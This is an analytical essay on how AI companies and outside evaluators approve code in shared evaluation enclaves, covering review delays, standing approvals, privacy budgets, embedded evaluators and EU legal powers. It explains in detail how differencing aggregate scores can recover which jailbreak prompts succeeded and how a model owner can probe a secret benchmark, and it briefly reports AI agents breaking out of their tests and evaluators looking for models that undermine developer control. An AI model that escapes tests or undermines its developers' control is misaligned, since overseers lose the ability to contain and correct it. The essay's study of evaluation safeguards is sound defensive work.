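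Over-reliance also casts doubt on the most encouraging figure in Yang and colleagues' paper, an estimate that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The estimate combines the bugs that human reviewers caught with those the agent caught, but the reviewers worked without seeing the agent's findings. If they had seen them and looked mainly where the agent pointed, as Tufano and colleagues' developers did, they might have missed some of the bugs they found on their own.

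The reviewer could avoid this by reading the code first and consulting the AI afterwards. That would probably improve protection, but it would add minutes to the review. Researchers could instead run the AI on their own code before submitting it and fix what it finds, which would prevent some refusals. This seems more likely to save time, although Tufano and colleagues left this use of AI to future work. Yang and colleagues recommend that an accountable person keep the final decision on any change with serious consequences, which would include almost any script that handles a company's weights.

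An evaluator that uses another company's chatbot to review the owner's inference code discloses the owner's trade secrets to that company. Using the owner's model avoids this, but the evaluator would then be relying on the owner's product to judge whether the owner's code is safe. An open model running on the evaluator's own computers avoids both problems, though its results may be less accurate.

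None of the published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 pilots mentions AI-assisted review. The investigation at OpenAI came closest, but the model helped read transcripts, not approve code.

### When reviewers can safely read less

All these remedies depend on reviewers being able to look at less detail without weakening the protection. They can do this if somebody else checks what they skip. For example, a lawyer and a security engineer can reasonably divide a review if the engineer compares the hashes and the lawyer reads the publication clause. But if each assumes that the other has checked a particular line of code, it may go unchecked.

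Suppose one careful reviewer catches 70% of leaks. Two equally careful reviewers, working independently, miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, which is more than the 30% one careful reviewer would miss. With these invented numbers, adding a second reviewer lets more leaks through if each catches fewer than about 45%.

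The calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. Two organisations that consult the same AI system may both miss whatever it misses, so their two approvals could provide little more assurance than one.

A script with several signatures has also had less double-checking than it might appear, because each side looks mainly for threats to its own secret. If the evaluator's reviewer skims the output section, the owner's reviewer has little reason to search it for threats to the evaluator's secret. Each side therefore needs to check that its own secret is protected, however many people on the other side have approved the script.

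As a simple precaution, the parties could record who checked each part of a computation, including the rebuild, the script and the output fields. A blank entry would mean that nobody had checked that part. The parties could still go ahead, as AVERI did when it accepted Gemini's uninspected code, but they would know which risk they were taking.

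## Approving rules instead of single runs

Per-computation approval requires a review of every run, however quick each review becomes. Under standing approval, reviewers approve a rule once, and software allows any run that meets it.

Based on the 2024 timings, twenty computations like the pilot's would take 9 hours 21 minutes (20 × 28:03) if approved one by one. If one approval covered all twenty, they would take about 51 minutes (26:52 for the people and 23:40 for the machines). The gap is wider when approvers reply by email. In the earlier model, two approvers replying in parallel take a day and a half on average, so twenty successive runs would mean 30 days of waiting if each run needed its own approval, compared with a day and a half under a standing approval.

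The 51-minute figure is based on the assumption that reviewing the batch takes no longer than reviewing one run. That is reasonable if the runs differ only in a random seed. Review takes longer if the runs use different code, because somebody has to read all of it. It also takes longer if the evaluator can't say in advance what the later runs will be, because the reviewers then have to think through everything the rule would permit. The reviewers also have to consider the outputs both individually and together, because two harmless results can reveal a secret when someone compares them, and twenty outputs make 190 pairs.

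The rule also saves less time when some runs fall outside it. If five of the twenty need their own 27-minute reviews, the total rises to about 3 hours 5 minutes.

A rule also saves less time if later reviews go faster than the first. If each later review takes five minutes, as assumed earlier, the parties could approve all twenty runs one by one in about two hours. Negotiating a rule for three hours would then take about an hour longer, unless the parties used the rule again.

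### A policy for a whole project

The simplest kind of standing approval is a policy for one project. The evaluator with 200 secret biology questions might agree these conditions with the model's owner:

- The script and the model checkpoint stay the same.
- Each run uses either all 200 questions or one of four fixed groups of 50.
- The temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, may vary between 0 and 1.
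- The only output is the total score, which goes to both parties.
- The approval expires after 20 runs or 14 days.

Anything else needs fresh consent. The limit on runs also limits how much a dishonest owner could smuggle out in the scores.

A policy can reveal what a benchmark contains if even one setting allows too much freedom. Suppose the parties also let the owner vary the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each question. The owner could tell the model to refuse any question about anthrax and see how far the score fell. Twenty runs with twenty different topics would show the owner roughly what the benchmark covers, even though every run used the approved script and returned only a total score. A short list of permitted system prompts would therefore be safer than free text.

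OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, offers an analogy because people approve each project but not each run within it. Researchers write code against dummy data, and the platform runs it where general practitioners' real records are held, without giving researchers the records themselves. Trained staff check the resulting tables before release, and the public can see a log of what each project has run. *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson and colleagues, 2020), the platform's first large study, covered more than 17 million adults.

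That shows that the arrangement can work on very sensitive data at a large scale, but not how much time it saves. The comparison is also limited because OpenSAFELY's output checkers work for the service and are allowed to look at the tables. In a double-blind evaluation, a checker from either side might learn the other side's secret from the output.

### A menu of vetted functions

The parties could instead approve a set of functions and let researchers combine them freely. The set might include functions that run a question set, compute an average score and compare two checkpoints. Reviewers would read each function once, however many studies used it.

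DataSHIELD, another system for health data, works this way. Each hospital or research institute keeps its own records and installs a set of approved functions. A researcher sends commands remotely and receives summary statistics, such as an average or regression coefficients. The functions also apply disclosure rules. For example, by default DataSHIELD doesn't return a table in which a cell describes only one or two people.

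Checking each function separately is not enough, though. In *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (2023), Huth and colleagues reconstructed protected records by choosing the inputs to basic DataSHIELD operations and combining the outputs. These operations, which included means and covariances (measures of how two quantities vary together), are each routine in statistics. A menu for AI evaluations would have the same problem, and its users might have a commercial reason to look for such combinations.

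### What approving every change prevents

Reviewers who approve a rule can no longer stop a bad run that the rule permits. There are no data on how often per-run reviews catch bad runs in AI evaluation. The nearest measurements come from software companies, some of which require a manager or a committee to approve every change to their systems.

The book *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on about 23,000 survey responses gathered by the research programme DORA. It reports that teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to get them into use and recovered from failures more slowly. Their changes failed just as often as other teams'. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

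These are correlations in what people said about their own workplaces. Fragile systems may both slow a company down and make it more inclined to set up committees. The analogy with co-governance is also weak because a software team can usually reverse a faulty change within hours, but nobody can recall stolen weights or leaked questions. The outside approver in DORA's surveys also works for the same company as the programmer, so the approver's job is to catch mistakes, not to guard against the programmer.

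DORA's findings cast doubt on whether a distant manager's approval adds much to a review by someone who understands the code, but they are a poor reason to drop the only review by the party whose secret is at stake.

### How two harmless results reveal a third

The main objection to standing approval is that a rule may apply to each output in isolation. For example, an evaluator might have 100 prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. The model's owner lets the evaluator see only the violation rate, because a list of the prompts that worked would show how to defeat the model's safeguards.

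The first run returns 12 violations in 100 prompts. The evaluator drops one prompt, runs the test again and gets 11 in 99, so the dropped prompt must have caused a violation. A result of 12 in 99 would have meant that it didn't. Either way, the evaluator learns the result for one prompt from two totals that the owner was willing to release. Repeating this for every prompt takes 101 runs in total and reveals all 100 individual results.

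The inference assumes that the model answers the other 99 prompts the same way both times. At a high temperature it may not, so the evaluator would have to repeat the runs and average the results, which slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

Approving each computation separately doesn't automatically solve the problem either. A reviewer who sees only the second request has no reason to refuse it, though one who remembers the first may wonder why somebody wants the same test with one prompt missing. A rule would flag the second request only if its authors had included a check for this.

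The most direct answer is a minimum-change rule, under which the software refuses any run whose prompts differ from an earlier run's by fewer than, say, ten. If the second run gives 11 violations in 90, the evaluator learns that one of the ten dropped prompts produced a violation, but not which one. However, an evaluator that finds a misprint in one prompt can no longer remove just that prompt and run the rest again. It has to drop nine good prompts as well, or keep the bad one.

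Comparing runs two at a time isn't enough, as these three show:

| Prompts used | Violations |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 12 |
| 1 to 50 | 7 |
| 51 to 99 | 4 |

Any two of these runs differ by at least 50 prompts, so they easily satisfy the rule. But 12 − 7 − 4 = 1, which reveals that prompt 100 succeeded.

To catch this, the software needs a log of every query and has to check whether the new total, added to or subtracted from old ones, would reveal the result for a single prompt. The log must cover everyone who can use the prompts. Otherwise, one researcher could ask for the first total and a colleague for the second. Even with a complete log, some totals reveal every result without any subtraction, such as a score of 0 in 10.

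Fixing the groups in advance avoids most of the checking. In the biology policy above, the four groups don't overlap, so adding and subtracting their totals can't isolate a question. But the evaluator can't form new groups after seeing the results, which is often when it most wants to.

Rounding also helps, but only for some pairs of counts. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to hide very small counts and round the rest to the nearest five. Both 12 and 11 round to 10, so this pair would reveal nothing. But 13 and 12 round to 15 and 10, so that pair would still reveal the result.

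### Automatic release within a privacy budget

Besides adding noise to each result, differential privacy keeps a running total of how much the results could have revealed, which is how it deals with combinations. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

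In the prompt test, a record is the result on one prompt. Under the inequality, changing this result can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can infer about the result from the output. With ε = 1, someone who initially thought a prompt was equally likely to have succeeded or failed could become at most 73% sure of the result. With ε = 5, they could become up to 99.3% sure, so the inequality gives very little protection.

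The epsilons of successive outputs add up, so the parties can set a total, the privacy budget, and let the software release results automatically until the researcher has used it up. The guarantee holds however the researcher combines the outputs, so the parties don't have to predict specific attacks.

This makes the results less accurate. A common method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, so the result is off by 1/ε on average. In the table, each run gets an equal share of a total budget of 1.

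| Runs | ε per run | Average error in violations | On 100 prompts | On 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 points | 0.2 points |

With 100 prompts and 20 runs, the noise would hide a true rate of 12%, but it would hardly affect the result with 10,000 prompts. Privacy budgets therefore suit large datasets, but many secret benchmarks are small because experts have to write the questions by hand.

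A budget also means researchers have to rehearse on mocks, because a run with a bug uses as much of it as a successful one. If a benchmark has ten rewordings of one question and the model treats them all alike, the ten results together get much weaker protection than one result would.

A budget hides individual results but reveals the overall rate by design, and it can't make a transcript of the model's answers safe to release. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI received all of Gemini's responses, so a budget could not have hidden individual results from AVERI.

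### The Christchurch Call studies

OpenMined tried budgets and human review together at two online platforms in 2023. The work grew out of the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, when a terrorist killed 51 people and broadcast the shooting live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then joined the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on extremist content, including one to review how the companies' algorithms might steer people towards it. Outsiders could hardly check the algorithms' effects without access to data that the companies regarded as private or commercially secret.

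New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter started a project in September 2022 to build tools for such research. The project's first phase ended in November 2023, according to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website. By then, PySyft was running at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and four outside researchers had sent queries to both.

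According to OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy, LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows on public posts. Each row held the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Dailymotion's data linked each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The first researcher gathered basic statistics from both platforms to help the others plan their studies. This suits a privacy budget because researchers can reuse a published statistic as often as they like without using any more of the budget.

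Beers and Toner describe one study at Dailymotion. The company loaded its data onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to write code with. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of exactly how it would answer the question. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

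LinkedIn required differentially private queries, and its data managers set a budget for each, which PySyft enforced automatically. The researchers studied how LinkedIn's algorithm distributed job advertisements across industries and compared the platform with Dailymotion. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations.

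OpenMined offered both manual and automated ways of applying differential privacy. Its case study explains that manual methods let organisations get comfortable with an unfamiliar technology, while automated ones allow more scale and flexibility later. Moving from manual to automated methods is a plausible route to standing approval. A company that has checked fifty noisy results by hand and never wanted to withhold one may be willing to let the software release later results without a manual check.

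The case study also lists as a benefit that data owners can review code "on their own time, at their own pace". This is convenient for the owner but can lengthen the researcher's wait. The case study doesn't report how long the reviews took or how many proposals the platforms turned down, so we can't tell from it whether the budgets saved time.

The studies support the claim that two willing companies could answer questions about very large datasets without handing them over. That is narrower than OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Bandy and Buckley, who wrote the technical report on the project with Chen and Bhatia, have also co-written OpenMined publications, so the report is not a fully independent assessment of the software. The platforms also had an easier task than an AI company would, because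 an error of 20 is negligible in 70 million rows. Even if one user appeared in 100 rows and the noise had to be 100 times as large, the error would be about 0.003% of the rows.

### Agreements that last beyond one project

Legal agreements can also be reusable. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) announced a collaborative research agreement under which OpenMined and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, will study how to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. They plan to use PySyft, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

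Under the agreement, the two organisations don't have to negotiate a new research contract for every experiment. It isn't standing approval in the sense used above, because NIST doesn't name any model owner that has joined or any class of computations that anyone has approved in advance. CAISI would still need an AI company's consent to test its model in an enclave. But if the work produces a standard set of terms, the next company may have less to negotiate.

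American medical research has tried this on a much larger scale. A study at 30 hospitals used to need approval from 30 ethics boards, which could each ask for different changes. In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health began to require a single board for most multi-site studies it funds, and in January 2020 federal rules extended the requirement to most other federally funded ones. The other hospitals sign agreements to rely on that board's decision. More than a thousand institutions have joined SMART IRB, a master agreement that they sign once and can use for any number of studies.

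The best-known measurement predates the mandate. In *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, Wagner and colleagues (2010) surveyed staff at cancer research sites, some of which used the central board and some their own. Reviews were about 34 days faster at sites that used the central board, and research staff spent about six hours less on each. But the central board cost about $55,000 a month more to run than it saved, partly because some sites didn't use it as intended.

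Approval times were shorter where sites relied on a central board, but sites had chosen whether to join, so those that joined may already have been quicker. Wagner and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reviews. Their survey also can't show whether times fell nationally after 2018, when hospitals that had never wanted a central board had to use one.

The analogy supports sharing reviews among parties with the same interests. The 30 hospitals all want to protect patients, so one board can act for them. Ten evaluators could similarly share one security review of an enclave. But a model owner and an evaluator each have secrets to protect from the other, so neither could sensibly let the other's reviewer decide for both.

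### Evaluators inside the company

An AI company can also give outside evaluators continuing access to its internal systems, so that they can run tests without asking each time. Anthropic pledged to do this in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge and give evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), 33 days after the pledge, that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are excluded, though Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture after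 an internal sign-off when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR thus has standing approval for most things but needs approval for each request to see the architecture, the most sensitive item.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the first by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards, so an evaluator can earn broader approval by using a narrower one well.

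Under this arrangement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, only three weeks after the announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Standing access had removed many of the approvals needed before the work, but a large one remained afterwards, covering which evidence METR could publish.

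OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Most test models for dangerous behaviour, while Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access that depends on what each evaluation needs, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

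Transluce published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, due to begin in early December, to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

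| Arrangement | What the evaluator can use without asking again | What still needs the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | The model's architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Substantive talks with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Any further access |
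| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | The scope of a planned second assessment |

Critics thought OpenAI had retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

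Both could be right, since the terms fall far short of employee-like access but go beyond sending prompts through an API. The speed of the work will depend on how often the assessors need more access than the terms allow. A narrow standing approval can bring back the repeated bargaining it was meant to replace. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes him as asking colleagues why they were having these negotiations at all, given Altman's promise.

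Embedding also gives up part of the protection that co-governance is meant to give the evaluator's secrets. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, so any secret questions they bring will pass through systems that OpenAI controls. Contracts, screening and redaction protect the company's secrets, but the evaluator's have little technical protection. This matters less when the evaluator mainly reads the company's own records, as Transluce will, than when it brings an unpublished benchmark.

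Continuing access can make an evaluator dependent on the company in a way that approval for a single script doesn't. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of another embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but doesn't otherwise pay it. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Enclaves with standing approval might give outside auditors some of the speed of embedded evaluators, but no company has yet tried this with a leading model.

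Transluce has promised to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it includes the dates of each request and answer, readers can work out how much of the six weeks it was waiting for OpenAI.

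## Who can refuse, and what happens when agreement fails

Even a complete log of requests and answers wouldn't record why an answer took nine days. The reviewers may have needed that long to read the code, or the company may have preferred not to answer. A delay caused by reviewing ends when the reviewers finish, but a party with the power to refuse can withhold its consent for as long as it gains by doing so.

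### Three ways to stop a run

In the double-blind procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the owner and the evaluator can each withhold approval, and whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off.

The first two vetoes are formally equal, but an evaluator that refuses loses the evaluation it wanted. An owner that never wanted the test loses nothing by refusing, unless it needs the result to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers.

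The host can still stop a run after everyone has approved it. If it shuts down the enclave partway through, the parties have to start a new enclave, check its attestation report and upload everything again. The host can't read results inside the enclave, so it wouldn't know whether the model was doing badly. But if the parties release results in stages, a model owner hosting the enclave could see the first scores and stop the rest, and the shutdown might look like an ordinary fault. The evaluator or a third party would be a safer host. The cloud provider still controls the physical machine, though, so Google could presumably have stopped a run in the 2026 pilots whoever the host was.

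### Running out the clock

Suppose a company will start selling a new model on day 15. On day 1, an evaluator submits a script to test the model on 200 secret biology questions.

| Day | What the owner does | Why this is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Asks how the grading function works | The function is hard to read |
| 6 | Asks for a rehearsal with longer mock questions | The real ones might be too long for the model |
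| 9 | Replaces the model with a newer checkpoint, so approval starts again | The results should describe the model on sale |
| 12 | Reports that its security reviewer is away until day 16 | People take holidays |
| 15 | Starts selling the model | It announced the date months ago |

An owner can prevent a test without ever refusing it, by reviewing it slowly. A careful owner could be just as slow in good faith, which makes deliberate stalling hard to prove. As an invented example, suppose 10 out of 100 owners stall on purpose, and that stallers miss a two-week deadline 90% of the time while honest owners miss it 30% of the time. Then 9 stallers and 27 honest owners would miss the deadline, and an evaluator that accused all of them of stalling would be wrong three times out of four. This is why a slow review damages an owner's reputation less than an open refusal.

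The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a case that outsiders would struggle to classify as a refusal. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but the talks hadn't reached the point of discussing access. A spokesperson called them "good exchanges" and avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. This isn't evidence that Anthropic was stalling, because the Commission may not have made a request.

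Evaluators can also use deadlines to bargain. If an owner needs an outside assessment before launch, the evaluator could withhold approval until it gets better publication terms. Brundage and colleagues note that qualified assessors may be scarce, and an evaluator with few competitors can ask for more.

Which side benefits from delay depends mainly on what happens on day 15 if the parties still haven't agreed. If the model goes on sale anyway, delay hurts the evaluator. If the launch has to wait for the test, delay hurts the owner, who will probably find someone to fill in for its security reviewer.

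### The price of requiring consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied the general problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how people would choose the rules for making decisions together. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one member of a group of N people, in which some number k must agree before the group acts. The member faces two costs:

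- The external cost, C(k), is the harm the member expects from decisions that others make against its interests. It falls as k rises and reaches zero when k = N, because then nobody can act without the member's consent.
- The decision cost, D(k), is the time and effort the member spends on reaching agreement. It rises with k, and very steeply as k approaches N.

The member should prefer the rule that minimises C(k) + D(k).

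Bargaining explains the steep rise. If a group of ten needs only six consents, it can turn to someone else when one member makes unreasonable demands, but if it needs all ten, each member controls something essential and can hold out for most of the benefit. Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. Quicker reviews therefore help to preserve vetoes as well as saving time, because they make unanimity easier to reach.

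To apply this to evaluations, suppose five organisations share an enclave: a model owner, two evaluators, an auditor and a government institute. The table gives invented costs to the owner, in thousands of dollars, for decisions about the order of runs and decisions about which code may use the weights.

| Consents needed | Cost of deciding | Expected harm, order of runs | Total | Expected harm, code using the weights | Total |
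|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 800 | 802 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 600 | 604 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 400 | 408 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The owner does best with a quorum of four for decisions about the order of runs, and with unanimity for decisions about code that uses its weights. It would still choose unanimity for that code if deciding took thirteen times as much time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude that a person whom a decision could seriously damage will accept only a rule close to unanimity, and may prefer no collective action at all. In an evaluation, no collective action means that the owner doesn't take part.

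### Why a quorum is hard to accept

With only two parties, a quorum short of unanimity lets either one act alone, so the evaluator could run any code on the owner's weights. Such a quorum needs at least three parties to offer any protection, and even then it protects some much better than others.

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, also from *The Calculus of Consent*, gives the example of towns where property owners can block a change in the permitted use of nearby land if 20% of them object. Getting 80% to consent is far easier than getting everyone to. The rule also gives each neighbour some protection, because a change that would ruin one garden would often ruin several, and their owners can object together. A model owner has no one in the same position to object with it, because if the other four organisations approve a script that leaks the weights, only the owner loses its secret.

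Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose a rule without knowing who will be in the minority later. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others might accept a quorum. The parties to an evaluation know from the start who owns the weights and who wrote the questions, so each can see which decisions would threaten it.

Adding a neutral tie-breaker creates a two-out-of-three rule, so a script the owner refuses still runs if the tie-breaker sides with the evaluator. Decisions would be quick, and Buchanan and Tullock recognise that giving one person the final say removes the time and effort of bargaining. They add that nobody would rationally hand over important decisions to someone whose choices might harm them. Even a tie-breaker who was right 99 times out of 100 could approve one script that leaks the weights.

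A quorum works better inside one organisation, where everyone is protecting the same secret. An owner could let any two of its three security reviewers sign for it. In the earlier model, where each reply takes a day on average, the second of three replies arrives after an average of 20 hours, compared with 36 hours if two named reviewers must both reply. The parties could also use a quorum for matters such as scheduling, while each keeps a veto over code that touches its own secret.

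### Three views of the veto

An owner's best argument for reviewing every run is that nobody can recall leaked weights. Hurel and colleagues list exploitation by state-sponsored actors as a risk of giving outsiders access. If a leak would cost the owner $1 billion, spending $500 of staff time on a review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a leak by more than one in two million. A leak would also harm others, since whoever stole the weights could remove the model's safety training.

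This is a strong argument for letting the owner refuse code that might leak the weights, but a much weaker one for letting it refuse a safe test to avoid an embarrassing result. The sum also leaves out the evaluator's lost time and the risk to the public from an untested model. These are external costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, because the owner imposes them on others by refusing.

Evaluators who object to the veto argue that an audit isn't independent if its subject can choose the tests. Suppose an evaluator proposes ten tests, and the owner blocks the two it expects the model to fail. The evaluator then reports that the model passed all eight tests it took, which is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an unused veto can influence an evaluator that hopes to test the owner's next model. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who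 probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that too much company control over the evaluator's notes and records could make an assessment less credible.

But evaluators need a veto to protect their questions, so they can't consistently object to all vetoes. They could more defensibly demand that the owner refuse only for security reasons and state those reasons. If evaluators could also publish a list of refused tests, readers would at least know, for example, that ten tests had been proposed when only eight were run.

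Beers and Toner would go further, with a law that requires owners to cooperate with important research even when they would rather decline, and that protects auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals. They argue that privacy-enhancing technology means privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. But they note that owners could still approve or deny every research question in OpenMined's projects so far, and that many companies may be less willing than those that volunteered. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed American law that would make social media companies give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

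This deals with a reluctant owner better than any improvement in software could. Its weak point is the premise that technology has already resolved the owner's legitimate concerns. When Beers and Toner wrote, the enclave pilot they relied on had used only public assets, and even in 2026 AVERI had to accept code it couldn't inspect. A law that forced an owner to approve a script would also remove the review that catches leaks. A safer law would require the owner to cooperate with the research but allow objections to a particular script on security grounds, with someone else judging each objection.

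### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a provider is complying with the law when the information it has already demanded isn't enough, or it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access. Each request for access must state its purpose, the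 deadline and the fines for not complying.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider can't grant access but make the model too slow to test, and it can order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Switching off logging addresses the evaluator's side of the privacy problem without an enclave, but the Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

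The provider has no veto over who does the work. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the provider may raise concerns about whether they meet the legal criteria, such as independence. The Commission can dismiss an expert if those concerns "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't qualify. It must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging independence. This rule seems sensible, but it could count against the most experienced evaluators, many of whom have worked under such contracts.

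These rules replace the owner's consent with an order, but they leave several things open:

- The regulation sets no standard number of days for access. The Commission chooses a deadline each time, and a provider could presumably argue that it needs longer.
- The power belongs to the Commission. A non-profit with its own benchmark can't use it unless the Commission appoints it.
- A launch doesn't automatically wait for an evaluation. The Commission can urgently order a provider to keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law.

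So far, the Commission has used gentler powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about independent external evaluations. In early November, after the incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

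Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January and that fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. The Commission replied that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers, so no company has publicly faced an order to open its model under Article 92. The first such order might also lead to a legal dispute, because the Act has exemptions for research and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

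### Deadlines for researchers, and audits in Illinois

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to what Beers and Toner want because it serves outside researchers. It covers data held by very large platforms and search engines, for research on systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researchers and their project, then sends the company a request with a deadline for providing access.

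The company can't ignore the request, but it has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

This allows disagreement about which alternative data would be good enough. The company's 15-day period starts only after the coordinator has approved the researchers, and that approval can take longer than 15 days. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a single regulator handles much of the work.

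Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. That access falls under a different part of Article 40, so the case didn't test how a coordinator would handle an objection about trade secrets. Article 40 also doesn't address how to keep a researcher's test questions secret, which is the harder half of a double-blind evaluation.

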